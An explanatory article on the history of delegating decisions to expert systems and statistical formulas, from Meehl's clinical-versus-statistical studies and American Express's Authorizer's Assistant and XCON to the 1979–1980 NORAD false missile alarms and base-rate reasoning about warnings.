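# Expert systems in financial, executive and military decision making: where delegating judgement to machines has gone wrong

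## What an expert system is, and why formulas were trusted over judgement

An expert system is a computer program that applies if-then rules, taken from human experts, to the facts of a case and returns advice or a decision. Research on expert systems began in the 1960s, and their commercial use grew rapidly in the 1980s. *Commercial Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (Kingston, 1989) lists bacterial infections, oil prospecting, car engine faults and loan applications among their subjects. Kingston thought that few AI programs matched an experienced person, but that many did not need to, because a program that took over the routine part of someone's job could be worth buying.

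Banks, companies and armed forces have delegated judgements to expert systems, then to statistical models, and most recently to language models. Delegation means letting a machine's output settle a question that a person would otherwise have judged, even if a person signs it off. Much of the evidence that made delegation look reasonable predates the software. Since 1928, researchers had compared trained professionals' predictions with those from simple arithmetic on the same cases, and the arithmetic had usually done at least as well.

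### Three rules and one purchase

An expert system has three main parts. The knowledge base holds the rules. The inference engine is a general program that matches the rules against the facts and draws conclusions. The explanation facility reports which rules produced the result. Because the rules are stored separately from the engine, a bank can change its credit policy by editing a rule without changing the rest of the program.

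Suppose a card issuer has a knowledge base of three rules, invented here for illustration:

1. If a purchase costs more than four times the cardholder's average monthly spending, then the purchase is unusual.
2. If the purchase is unusual and the cardholder has missed a payment in the past year, then recommend refusal.
3. If the purchase is unusual and the cardholder has missed no payment in the past year, then recommend approval after an identity check.

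A cardholder with a clean payment record, who spends $400 a month on average, tries to buy a television for $1,900. The engine starts with rule 1. The price is more than four times the monthly average, or $1,600, so the engine adds a new fact to the case, "the purchase is unusual". That fact meets the first condition of rule 2, but the clean record fails the second, so rule 2 does not apply. Both conditions of rule 3 are met, so the engine recommends approval after an identity check. It finds no further rule to apply and stops. If the clerk asks why, the explanation facility displays rule 3, then rule 1, then the figures that satisfied them.

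The clerk can follow every step, which was a large part of the appeal. But the explanation shows only how the system got from the recorded facts to its conclusion, not whether those facts are correct. If someone had mistakenly entered another customer's missed payment on this record, the engine would have recommended refusal with an equally orderly explanation. The rules also don't cover every case. A television at $1,590 triggers none of them, so the system can't advise on it unless somebody writes a fourth rule.

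### Scoring models and language models

A scoring model is a formula fitted to past cases that turns facts about a new case into a number, such as a probability of default (failure to repay). No expert dictates the weights. The issuer collects several thousand old purchases, notes which customers later defaulted, and lets a statistical procedure find the weights that best separate them from the customers who paid. The result, again with invented figures, might be:

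z = −6 + 0.5 × (price ÷ average monthly spending) + 1.2 × (missed payments in the past year)

probability of default = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z))

The television costs 4.75 times the cardholder's monthly spending, so z is about −3.6 and the probability of default about 2.6%. One missed payment would raise it to about 8.1%. The issuer still has to choose a cut-off, say 5%, above which it refuses. The three rules refused any unusual purchase after a missed payment, but under the formula a lower price can make up for the missed payment. Anyone can inspect the weights, but the old cases determine whether a weight is 1.2 or 0.8, and no manager can defend that number as policy.

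A language model is an AI system, trained on text, that can answer questions and draft documents. An agent is a language model that can also take actions. A language model can read the cardholder's letter of explanation, which neither the rules nor the formula can take as input. Its behaviour depends on a vast number of numerical weights, and nobody can read them as a set of rules that explains its reasons. It will explain a recommendation if asked, but the explanation is also generated text and may not match the computation that produced the recommendation.

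### Who decides, on paper and in practice

Any of these programs can have one of four levels of involvement in a decision. At the first level, the program only provides information, such as showing the clerk that the purchase is nearly five times the usual monthly spending. At the second, it recommends approval or refusal and the clerk decides. Software that does either is called decision support, and an arrangement has a "human in the loop" if a person must approve each recommendation before it takes effect. At the third level, the program acts unless a person vetoes the action. For instance, it might approve the purchase after thirty seconds if the clerk does nothing. At the fourth, it acts alone.

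The amount of judgement a procedure officially delegates to a formula can differ from the amount it delegates in practice. In an early example, the psychologist Robyn Dawes's *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979) named four American universities that ranked applicants by formula and then let people make the final selection among those above a cut score. Officially, people chose the students, but the formula alone rejected everyone below the cut.

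Heavy workloads, short deadlines and automation bias can have a similar effect. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice without adequate checking, or to miss problems because the machine did not flag them. How often people overrule a machine is a weak measure of how carefully they check it. If the machine is nearly always right, a clerk who checks everything and a clerk who checks nothing will both nearly always agree with it, and their decisions will differ only when it is wrong.

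### Clinical against statistical prediction

Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, published *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* in 1954. In "clinical" prediction, a trained person looked over the facts of a case and formed an opinion. In "statistical" or "actuarial" prediction, a formula or table combined the facts, so a clerk could do it. Meehl gathered the studies that had tried both methods on the same kind of case.

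The oldest comparison of a formula with expert judgement was a 1928 parole study. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) reports that the sociologist Ernest Burgess counted how many of 21 factors were favourable for each of 3,000 parolees from Illinois prisons. Prison psychiatrists also judged the parolees. They were slightly better than the count at predicting success but much worse at predicting failure, and they left many cases undecided, while the count covered everyone.

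In another study, which Theodore Sarbin published in 1943, counsellors at the University of Minnesota predicted the first-term grades of 162 students from test scores, questionnaires and an interview. A clerk put just two numbers, school rank and an aptitude score, into an equation. The equation's predictions correlated .45 with the men's actual grades and .70 with the women's (0 means no correlation and 1 a perfect one). The counsellors' predictions correlated .35 and .69. Meehl's book called the difference insignificant, but Grove and Meehl later called the gap for men significant. The sample of 73 men is too small to rely on that gap, but the extra information and the interview clearly didn't make the counsellors more accurate than the equation.

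Meehl counted 16 to 20 such studies, depending on how strictly one chose them. In all but one, the formula did about as well as the clinician or better, according to a passage from the book's conclusion quoted in Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. Grove and Meehl later removed that exception because of a statistical error in the original. Meehl cautioned that nearly all the studies dealt with predicting success in training, reoffending, or recovery from serious mental illness. He also noted that little was known about the skill of some of the clinicians, and that some formulas had been tested only on the cases used to set their weights, which makes a formula look more accurate than it is.

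### Why crude formulas did well

Dawes's paper made the result seem even stranger. A linear model multiplies each predictor by a weight and adds up the products. Dawes and a colleague, Bernard Corrigan, had tested what happens when the weights are bad. They put the predictors on a common scale, made sure each pointed in the right direction, and drew the weights at random, ten thousand times for each of five data sets. They also tried equal weights. The figures below are correlations with the true outcome.

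| What was predicted | Average human judge | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights, on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis, 861 patients | .28 | .30 | .34 | .46 |
| Grades of 90 Illinois students, judged at Illinois | .33 | .51 | .60 | .57 |
| Grades of the same students, judged at Oregon | .37 | .51 | .60 | .57 |
| Later faculty ratings of Oregon students | .19 | .39 | .48 | .38 |
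| Artificial values of drawn ellipses | .84 | .84 | .97 | not given |

Equal weights beat the average judge in every comparison, and they also beat weights fitted by regression in the three student comparisons. Sample size probably explains why they did not beat the fitted weights in the first row, which used psychiatric data. Dawes wrote that fitted weights are unstable until there are about 15 or 20 cases per predictor. The psychiatric data had about 78 patients per predictor, and the Illinois data had 9 students per predictor.

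On this account, people are good at knowing which facts matter and in which direction, but poor at combining them. Dawes cited a study in which doctors coded biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease and then rated the overall severity of each case. The ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but a formula that used the same doctors' codings did. Kuncel (2013) looked back over later reviews and drew the same distinction between collecting information, which people do well, and combining it, which they do poorly.

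One of Dawes's examples came from banking. Robert Libby had asked 43 loan officers to predict, from five financial ratios for each firm, which 30 of 60 firms would go bankrupt within three years. They were right 74% of the time on average. A single ratio, assets to liabilities, was right 80% of the time, and only 9 of the 43 officers beat it. Dawes made this comparison after the outcomes were known, which may overstate the ratio's accuracy, although properly tested linear models had reached about 78% on the same task. A more serious limit is the base rate, meaning how common bankruptcy is before any score is considered. Half of Libby's firms failed, so a bank whose borrowers fail far less often cannot expect the same proportion of its warnings to be right.

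The formulas were still not good predictors in absolute terms. A dean told Dawes that a correlation of .4 was not much better than the admissions committee's .2, since "twice nothing is nothing". Dawes replied that explaining 16% of the variation in outcomes is better than explaining 4%, and that the rest may not be predictable by anyone. This is a fair defence of using the formula to rank applicants, but a much weaker one for trusting it on any single applicant.

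### The meta-analysis

By the 1990s there were enough studies for a meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies statistically. William Grove, also at Minnesota, searched for every study published in English since the 1920s that compared human judgement with mechanical prediction on health or human behaviour. He excluded studies in which the human and the formula judged different people, or in which the formula used information the human lacked. That left 136 studies with 617 comparisons. He counted each study once, by its median difference, and counted one method as better only if it led by at least the equivalent of 60% correct against 50%.

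The formula predicted better than the humans in 64 studies, the humans did better in 8, and the two were about equal in the other 64. Training and experience made little difference to the humans' chances of beating the formula. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, the full report published by Grove, Zald and colleagues in 2000, put the formula's average advantage at about 10% and found the formula substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis.

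Formulas and experts tied about half the time, so the usual summary, that formulas beat experts, is an overstatement. Grove and Meehl prefer the formula when the two tie because it is generally cheaper, which is reasonable for an institution with thousands of cases. Both openly advocated mechanical prediction, but the design gave the experts an advantage, since in most of the studies they had all of the formula's information and more.

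It is less clear how much of this carries over to expert systems, because their rules come from the expert and not from outcomes. The nearest equivalent in Dawes's paper is a procedure called bootstrapping, in which researchers fit a formula to an expert's past judgements and then use it in the expert's place. These formulas usually predicted better than the experts they imitated, apparently because they applied the same policy every time. Formulas that weighted the facts equally did better still, so the experts contributed mostly by choosing which facts to use. Libby found that 77% of the loan officers outperformed the formulas built from their judgements, but when Lewis Goldberg rescaled the skewed ratios and reanalysed the data, 72% of the formulas outperformed the officers.

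### What the results depend on

The studies drew on many similar cases, which a bank's credit desk may have and a general's headquarters may not. Grove and Meehl suggest that a clinic unsure of a formula developed elsewhere should have a clerk count how often it is right and wrong over a few hundred patients. A board considering a merger, or an officer with a missile warning on the screen, does not have a few hundred earlier cases to check.

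A formula also needs circumstances to stay roughly as they were. Grove and Meehl argue that a formula can lose some of its advantage in a new clinic and still match the local staff. If it was 20% more accurate than clinicians elsewhere, it is still ahead after a drop of 10%. The argument works for populations that differ moderately, but they make an exception where there is positive reason to think the new group is extremely unlike the old one. Such reasons exist in markets and wars. The Minnesota students were not trying to outwit Sarbin's equation, but a borrower who learns what raises a score, or an enemy who learns what triggers an alarm, can change the relationship that the formula depends on.

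Someone must also learn how each case turned out, independently of the prediction. A lender never finds out whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. Even when the outcome can be observed, collecting the data for a prediction can influence the outcome people report. Dawes predicted how happy couples were from how often they made love minus how often they fought. The correlation with their own ratings was .40 in one study and .81 in another, and Dawes suspected that the second was higher because those couples rated their happiness after keeping the tally. In *The surprising power of simple predictions*, Harford (2026) likewise advises asking about the relationship before counting.

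Finally, a formula needs accurate inputs. The researchers gave the humans the same facts as the formulas, or more, so the studies compared ways of combining information and did not test what happens when the information is false. A person may notice an absurd figure, but a formula will add it to the rest unless its designers have built in a check.

### The broken leg

Meehl's book allows for one kind of case in which a person should overrule the formula. Suppose an equation gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but the professor's doctor reports that he has just broken a leg. The doctor's report should override the equation, because broken legs are too rare in the data for the equation to have a weight for them, while this one is easy to confirm and will almost certainly keep the professor at home.

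The broken-leg exception is sound, but people invoke it too often. In a study that Meehl reviewed, fourteen counsellors predicted the grades of 543 new students. When counsellors knew the formula's prediction and adjusted it, the result tended to be less accurate than the formula alone, though the difference was of borderline significance. Dawes reported that a veterans' hospital in Ann Arbor stopped using a diagnostic formula because it made "obvious errors", although nobody had shown that any clinician did better overall. The meta-analysis also suggests that decisive extra facts are rare or that judges fail to recognise them, since people with more information than the formula should otherwise have won more than 8 of the 136 studies.

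This problem appeared early in expert systems. Kingston observed that the American Express system for authorising card purchases could make no allowance for a customer who pleaded that it was winter and his wife had just had a premature baby. A human authoriser could make an allowance, but the plea differs from the professor's leg in that it may be a good reason for leniency without being any evidence that the customer will pay.

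## Rule-based advisers in banks and companies, 1980 to 1995

The Authorizer's Assistant was the American Express system that could make no allowance for a premature baby. It dealt only with whether to approve a particular card charge, and it became one of the most publicised corporate expert systems. It also lasted, whereas companies dropped most early commercial systems within a few years, often while the programs still did what their builders had promised.

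### The Authorizer's Assistant

American Express's mainframe approved most charges automatically. It typically referred a charge for review if the cardholder had not paid earlier charges, or if the size or frequency of the purchases suggested fraud. According to *Fighting Fraud with Machine Learning at American Express*, from Harvard's D3, merchants in 1988 still had to telephone for permission on large purchases, and an employee had to make a quick judgement.

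The Authorizer's Assistant checked these referred charges first. It collected the cardholder's past transactions and other information from up to 13 databases, then applied rules that its builders had drawn from experienced authorisers. It passed a charge to an authoriser, with a recommendation, only if the rules did not settle the matter, according to Dzierzanowski, Hestenes and Lawson (1992), in *The Credit Assistant*. Two of the three worked for American Express and the third for Inference Corporation, which sold American Express its expert-system software. Kingston adds that the program could suggest polite questions for the authoriser to ask the cardholder by telephone, and that another screen showed each conclusion with the company policy behind it.

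The program advised authorisers on some charges and decided others by itself. The authorisers saw only the charges that the rules had left open, so they would have struggled to notice when a faulty rule decided a charge.

The first prototype took almost six months to build and had 520 rules, a number that later passed 1,000, according to a Computerworld report quoted in Lemonodor's *Authorization Assistance* (2003). American Express changed its lending policy several times during development, and the builders could edit the rules to match.

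The best-known result comes from validation testing before the full rollout. The program authorised 96.5% of transactions correctly, against an average of 85% for human authorisers, and was usually much faster. Kingston, who reports the figures, lists Inference Corporation among the article's sources and doesn't define "correct". The definition matters because refused charges have no repayment record to check, so someone presumably had to judge at least those cases by opinion. If the experts who supplied the rules also supplied the right answers, the score shows that the program imitated them faithfully, which is useful but doesn't show that it could predict who would pay.

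The percentage also combines two errors with very different costs, refusing a good customer and approving a bad charge. To interpret it, readers need to know what share of referred charges deserved approval. If nine in ten did, an authoriser who approved everything would be right 90% of the time, which is better than the human average.

The program went into production in late 1988 and was in use across the United States by November 1989. The published figures for the rollout are less precise than those for the test. In late 1992 Harvey Newquist, a newsletter publisher who followed the AI business, wrote in *AI at AmEx*, an article in Dr. Dobb's, that the system did the work of 700 authorisers and that estimates of the savings ran to tens of millions of dollars. He does not compare unpaid charges, or the number of good customers turned away, before and after the change.

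### Credit reviews and telexes

In 1991 American Express added the Credit Assistant, which dealt with whole accounts. The company's statistical models flagged accounts that looked risky and put them in a queue. When an analyst opened a case, the Credit Assistant selected the facts that seemed to matter and recommended an action, from another look in a few weeks to cancelling the card. Part of its rule base worked out why the statistical models had flagged the account, which an analyst can't tell from a score alone.

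Analysts had needed an average of 22 mainframe transactions, or separate requests to the computer, to resolve a case. The Credit Assistant reduced this to one. According to Dr. Dobb's, the company estimated that productivity rose by 20% and that it saved at least $1.4 million a year. These figures don't measure whether the analysts' decisions improved. Legal compliance is probably the stronger argument for the system. A debt collection method that was lawful in Minnesota might be illegal in Maine, and the program applied the right state's law each time. Statutes are written as conditions and consequences, so they suit an expert system far better than an authoriser's hunches do.

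When volumes were unexpectedly high, managers could also use a control panel to let the program resolve certain cases without a person. Dzierzanowski and colleagues list this among the system's strengths. It would certainly shorten the queue, but it made the program's authority depend on how busy the office was. The better reason to extend that authority would have been a record of accurate decisions on that type of case.

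A few years earlier, Citibank had delegated a more modest task to a computer, extracting the details from free-text payment instructions. By the 1980s most international payment instructions reached banks in fixed formats that a computer could process, but a significant minority still came as free text, much of it by telex, in terse English full of abbreviations and typing errors. Data entry operators read each message and typed the details into a form. *The First Banking AI Application* (Sawyer, 2025), by the consultant who led the project to automate this work, reprints the paper that he and Kenan Sahin gave about it in 1989.

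The Intelligent Banking System went into production in 1985, processing telexes about funds transfers. One set of routines looked for particular items in each telex, such as the name of a bank. Rules then inferred further values from combinations of phrases and checked the values against one another. An average telex took about 30 seconds. The program identified over 80% of the required information, and an operator filled in the rest, usually one or two items. If a telex named Credit Suisse and the bank's database held several branches, the screen listed them all for the operator to choose from.

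Showing uncertainty in this way made the Citibank system safer than one that simply picked a branch. But the 80% measures how much the program filled in, and the paper doesn't report how much of that was wrong. A wrong account number is more dangerous than a blank one, because a blank gets an operator's attention. The paper describes the savings only in general terms, as fewer staff, happier customers and cheaper errors.

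### XCON

In 1986 the Citibank team moved its program from a specialised AI workstation to a VAX, a general-purpose computer made by Digital Equipment Corporation. Digital was already using its own expert system, XCON, to work out what each VAX order should contain.

Customers chose from a wide range of components, and some orders combined incompatible parts or left out parts the machine needed. Technical editors had checked the orders by hand, which held up production, and many attempts to automate the job had failed. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University then wrote a rule-based program for it, at first called R1. *R1* (McDermott, 1980) describes a system with 772 rules and data on 420 components. The rules were specific enough for the system to reach an acceptable configuration without generating several and comparing them.

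By 1986 XCON had processed 80,000 orders with 95% to 98% accuracy and was saving Digital an estimated $25 million a year, according to Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*. The accuracy figure deserves more trust than the one for the Authorizer's Assistant, because somebody would discover an error such as a missing cable when they tried to assemble the computer. Digital therefore had a steady supply of corrections that did not depend on the opinion of the experts behind the rules.

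But the product kept changing, and Digital could not simply run the program that Carnegie Mellon had delivered, as Polit, one of Digital's AI staff, explained in *R1 And Beyond* (1984). Most of the engineers assigned to maintain XCON had no background in AI, and none knew the language it was written in. They needed about a year and a good deal of help from the university before they could take it over. Polit thought maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system. Digital eventually set up a training programme for maintainers, with a fourteen-week course followed by a nine-month apprenticeship.

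### A new rule that breaks an old one

Adding a rule to an expert system is difficult even though each rule is a separate sentence, as the card issuer's three invented rules show. Rule 1 marks very expensive purchases as unusual. An unusual purchase is then refused if the cardholder has missed a payment (rule 2) and otherwise leads to an identity check (rule 3).

Suppose the issuer's fraud department notices that thieves test stolen cards with a quick run of small purchases. It adds a fourth rule:

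4. If the cardholder has already made five purchases in the past hour, then the purchase is unusual.

The department wants an identity check when a customer makes a sixth purchase within an hour, and it tests rule 4 on some customers with clean records. Rule 4 marks the sixth purchase as unusual, rule 3 calls for the identity check, and the department puts rule 4 into service. In December, a customer who missed one payment in March is Christmas shopping and buys a $12 paperback as the sixth purchase in an hour. Rule 4 marks it as unusual, rule 2 finds the missed payment, and the engine recommends refusal, although the department wanted only an identity check.

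Rule 2 was meant to stop people with a poor payment record from running up a large debt. When it was written, "unusual" could only mean "very expensive". Nobody has edited the rule since, yet it now blocks purchases of paperbacks. The explanation facility would display rule 2, then rule 4, and a clerk would find nothing wrong with either. To fix this, the issuer has to replace "unusual" with two terms, one for size and one for frequency, then find every rule that uses the old word and decide which sense its author meant.

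That takes a few minutes with four rules. A set of n rules has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and the table shows how the work could grow with a rule base the size of XCON's.

| XCON | Rules | Possible pairs of rules |
|---|---|---|
| As delivered in 1980 | about 750 | about 281,000 |
| When Digital took over maintenance, about a year later | about 1,000 | about 500,000 |
| About 1984 | 2,500 | about 3.1 million |
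| Late 1980s | about 6,000 | about 18 million |

Most pairs of rules have no term in common and cannot interfere, so the last column overstates the problem. But it omits faults that need three or more rules, and the refusal of the paperback required two rules and a particular kind of customer.

Developers had some defences. The Credit Assistant came with a regression test bed for checking the effect of changes to the rules. Such tests usually rerun stored cases and show which answers have changed. This would have caught the paperback case only if the stored cases included a small purchase, made in a rapid series, by someone who had missed a payment. *A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing* (Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues, 1993) describes another approach, which the telephone equipment maker AT&T took for its own order-configuring program. The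 developers wrote the product knowledge in a language that detected contradictions automatically. This helped them a great deal, but it would not have flagged rules 2 and 4, which are consistent with each other but together produce a result that nobody wanted.

Wright and colleagues had studied XCON's troubles before they began. Digital estimated that 40% to 50% of XCON's product knowledge changed every year. If that share applied to 6,000 rules, the maintainers had to revise 2,400 to 3,000 of them a year, or about ten every working day. The knowledge was too complex for any one person to maintain, so Digital divided the rules into modules and let people specialise. It also developed a new rule language and began to rewrite the system in it. Some of AT&T's products changed nearly as fast. Wright and colleagues point out that the knowledge engineers couldn't choose when to make updates, because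 salespeople have little use for a configurator that can't handle a new product on the day it goes on sale.

### What the experts left out

Often only part of the experts' knowledge got into the rules. In interviews, people tend to give the rules they know they follow, and the rest comes out when the program makes a mistake that an expert finds absurd. Polit describes designing a system and questioning the experts as overlapping stages, since what the builders learned could lead them to redefine the task. At AT&T, no one person had all the ordering knowledge, which was scattered across engineering drawings, paper guides and private spreadsheets, many of them out of date.

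Experts also disagreed with one another. The Credit Assistant took 18 months from conception to deployment, which its developers attributed to the time needed to settle the business requirements and get every American operations centre to agree on them. The company did end up with a single credit policy, which was part of what it wanted.

An if-then rule also asks experts to set down how the facts combine, which is the step that Dawes found people do poorly.

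Kingston gives the example that the Authorizer's Assistant could not use what a person would infer from the name of the shop or restaurant where the customer presented the card. A human authoriser would probably react differently to the same large charge from a jeweller and from a hospital, but the program treated the two charges alike if the cardholder's history was the same.

Researchers called expert systems brittle because they could perform well on the cases their builders had in mind and then fail abruptly just outside them. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, observed that these systems had a narrow focus and often gave no indication of where their knowledge ended. If no rule applies and the program returns nothing, there is little harm, because the clerk then has to think about the case. It is more dangerous when a rule applies to a case its author never imagined,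 because the program then issues its usual recommendation and explanation. American Express had some protection because unresolved charges went to a person, but this did not help with charges that the rules had resolved badly.

### Why companies gave them up

The one follow-up study, T. Grandon Gill's *Early Expert Systems: Where Are They Now?* (1995), suggests that something other than these weaknesses explains why so many expert systems disappeared. Gill started from a 1987 catalogue of commercial applications, traced an important subset of the systems by telephone, and gathered detailed information on each. By 1992 most of them had fallen into disuse or been abandoned, while about a third were thriving.

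Gill found that many systems were short-lived mainly for managerial reasons: users did not accept the system, the company could not keep the developers, the move from development to maintenance went badly, or the organisation's priorities shifted. Their short lives were not due to missed technical or economic targets.

American Express's first expert system, a 1984 program called K:Base, was supposed to get the best value from exchange rates on international transfers. A Dr. Dobb's column blames its failure on an overly broad scope and says the project ended amid bad politics and accusations that the vendor had promised too much. Late that year, the head of the card division set up a fund that paid the full cost of ambitious technology projects, about half of which American Express expected to fail. Some business units treated the fund as play money. The company then required the unit proposing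 a project to pay 40% of the cost and another interested unit to pay 20%, so at least two units would lose money if nobody used the result. *Beyond technology* (Goldsmith, 1990), written from inside American Express, described success with new technology as primarily a management issue.

The managerial explanation is correct but incomplete, because two of Gill's causes are partly technical. Losing a developer ends a system only if nobody else can understand the rules, and the handover to maintenance goes badly when each change may disturb rules written years before. XCON had these problems as severely as any system on record. It survived because Digital was willing to pay for training, specialists and a rewrite, and could justify the cost by savings of about $25 million a year. A firm whose system saved far less could meet every target in the original plan and still sensibly decide not to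 replace the one programmer who understood it, and the firm would then appear in Gill's results as a managerial failure.

The telephone survey may also be biased, because the people best able to answer questions about an abandoned program were presumably often those who had built or sponsored it, and they had some reason to blame the organisation. Gill's sample consisted only of expert systems, so it can't show whether they were abandoned faster than other business software of the period. A survival rate of a third over five years is disappointing but hardly a collapse, given that American Express expected half its experiments to fail.

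A later literature review was more favourable. *A Survey of Operational Expert Systems in Business (1980–1993)* found records of 440 expert systems in use and reported that many had cut the time for tasks from days to hours or less. The survey shows that companies adopted the technology widely, but it gives much less evidence of how long the systems lasted, because developers publish papers when a system goes into service and seldom when it is retired.

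Some expert systems may have survived unnoticed because companies kept them secret. In *American Express Authorizer's Assistant* (Hernandez, 2001), Richard Barfus, who ran a successor company to Inference, said that expert systems had gone "undercover" because clients did not want competitors to learn what worked. As a vendor, Barfus had an interest in saying this, but a customer confirmed that one such system had lasted. Marilyn Stark, the American Express director in charge of the Authorizer's Assistant, said that it had run around the clock since 1988 on its original rule base, which had never needed rewriting. The core had grown to more than 3,000 rules and the whole system to about 35,000. Barfus said that five people maintained it, whereas most organisations would assign 30 or 40 to a core system of that size.

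In April 2003 Jack Gray, who had worked on the project since the mid-1980s, wrote to a mailing list for programmers who used Lisp, the language of much early AI research. The project's staff had been asked to reassess the whole system, and Gray expected pressure to rewrite it in another language. Gray asked other businesses that used Lisp for testimonials to show to management.

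## Computers in missile warning and air defence, 1979 to 2024

When American Express started its first expert system in 1984, the American and Soviet armed forces had long relied on computers to detect incoming nuclear missiles. Most of these programs processed sensor data and did not use rules taken from experts. Formally, they only supplied information, the lowest of the four levels of involvement in a decision. An American Express authoriser who doubted a recommendation could telephone the customer, but military staff had little time to check a warning. A missile took about half an hour to fly between the two countries, and less if a submarine launched it. Podvig (2002), in *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System*, explains that because time is so short, the procedures for judging a warning have to be almost automatic. Commanders decided in advance what their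 staff should do when a warning appeared, so crews could start bomber engines in response to a number on a screen before anyone had judged whether it was correct.

### A test scenario on the live screens

On 9 November 1979 the screens at NORAD, the joint US and Canadian command that watches for attacks on North America, showed a mass Soviet missile raid. The data came from a test scenario that had somehow entered the live system. The same raid appeared at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles, and in the Pentagon's command centre.

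Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained the incident to President Carter in a memo, which White House military aide William Odom passed on with *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979). NORAD's staff could not tell at first that the attack was simulated, and they began the procedures for a real one. Within a minute, officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed that there was no sign of an attack in the satellite and radar data, which reached them by separate lines. NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles in flight, but the radars built to detect such missiles were working normally and had detected none. A conference of senior officers judged the warning false in less than six minutes.

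The alarm still launched ten fighters and the president's airborne command post, which took off without the president, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). In a memo, Brown told Carter that people had shown good judgement and that the system was fundamentally sound. But Brown had a reason to be reassuring, and his memo is hard to reconcile with another account. According to the headline of a later National Security Archive document collection, NORAD concluded that an "attack was underway" eight minutes after the screens showed 1,400 missiles.

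Early press reports blamed someone for loading the wrong tape. After four months of tests, NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), wrote that nobody could reproduce the exact failure, and left open whether a person, the computer or both had caused it. NORAD's response was sensible for this particular fault. It built a separate test facility for $16 million, according to GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), so that its programmers no longer had to test software on the live system.

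### Random twos

The next fault came in June 1980. NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to check that the lines were open. Each had the same format as a real attack report, with zeros where the numbers of missiles would go. A faulty 46-cent chip began changing some of the zeros to 2s. Hart and Goldwater (1980) traced the failure for the Senate in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*. The chip was in the equipment that put NORAD's results into messages after the computers had finished their analysis, so NORAD's own screens stayed clear and its staff could not see what they were sending to the other command posts.

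On 28 May 1980, displays at SAC falsely showed 2,020 incoming missiles, and those at the Pentagon's alternate command post showed 9,000. The numbers vanished after about six seconds, too quickly for anyone to alert the forces, but NORAD began a technical investigation. The fault recurred on 3 June and lasted half an hour. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) reconstructs that night from official documents that conflict in places.

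| Time, 3 June | False data on the screens | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 2:25 | SAC: 2 submarine-launched missiles, then 200 | At 2:27 SAC sent bomber and tanker crews to start their engines |
| 2:28 | SAC's screen cleared at about this time | NORAD reported that no sensor had detected anything; SAC had the engines shut down but kept the crews aboard |
| 2:31 | SAC: 2,020 land-based missiles | No recorded response |
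| 2:37 | Pentagon: 200 submarine-launched missiles | At 2:39 the duty officer called a conference of the command posts |
| About 2:40 | Pentagon: 220 land-based missiles, all shown as having already landed | NORAD assessed the information as false |
| 2:49 | Not recorded | The duty officer raised the call to a threat assessment conference, which brings in senior commanders |
| 2:51 | Not recorded | Pacific Command's airborne command post took off |
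| 2:54 to 2:58 | Not recorded | NORAD issued a formal "no", and the conference and SAC's alert ended |

Air Force staff told Hart and Goldwater's investigators that every command post had decided within minutes that the data were wrong. The sensors showed nothing, the numbers did not fit any pattern an attack would produce, and they differed from post to post. The senators concluded that the system as a whole had worked, because people had recognised the error and prevented any irrevocable step.

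*Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* draws nearly the opposite lesson, that a human in the loop guarantees very little. The officers could see from the sensor data that no attack was under way, but they kept working through their checklists because of the numbers on the other display. The events support this reading better, since the officers were right almost from the start but their procedures determined what they did. SAC's duty officer had instructions to alert the crews at any indication of attack. There was a case for starting engines before anyone was sure, because it was a small step and easy to reverse. The conference at 2:49 is much harder to defend. Hart and Goldwater explain that the duty officer called it to close the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But Pacific Command's procedures treated such a conference as a reason to launch its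 airborne command post, and the aircraft took off.

NORAD then ran the equipment in the same configuration to find the fault, and on 6 June the false missile warnings recurred. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980) told Carter that a software change meant to catch them had failed. SAC's crews ran to their aircraft again, and SAC stayed on alert for 13 minutes after the command posts had ended their conference. Afterwards NORAD changed the format of the line-check messages and installed a screen showing what it sent out. SAC told its duty officers that under most conditions they should compare NORAD's data with the sensors' before alerting the crews.

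Brown had been reassuring in November, but he now told Carter that the situation was very serious. He worried, among other things, that repeated false alarms would lead someone to ignore a real one.

### How often an alarm means an attack

Even a very accurate warning system will produce mostly false alarms if attacks are rare enough. Suppose the chance of an attack on any given day is 1 in 100,000, and the system detects 99% of attacks and raises a false alarm on one day in 1,000. Over a million days, it would detect an average of 9.9 out of 10 attacks and raise about 1,000 false alarms.

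chance that an alarm means an attack = 9.9 ÷ (9.9 + 1,000) ≈ 1%

The result here depends mostly on the base rate, 1 in 100,000. The table changes one assumption at a time. Its second system has the same error rates as the first, and the two systems' errors are independent.

| Assumption | Chance that the alarm means an attack |
|---|---|
| As above | 1% |
| The system detects every attack | 1% |
| False alarms on one day in 10,000 | 9% |
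| A second system also raises the alarm | 91% |
| A second system is working and shows nothing | 0.01% |
| A crisis raises the daily chance of attack to 1 in 1,000 | 50% |

Adding an independent second source helps enormously more than improving detection, which makes almost no difference. American designers had built the warning system on this principle, using satellites to detect the heat of a missile's engine and radars to track the missile. On 3 June the officers faced the situation in the fifth row of the table, in which one display showed an alarm but working sensors detected no missiles. NORAD's display looked like a separate source but could not count as one, because it was supposed to summarise data from the same sensors.

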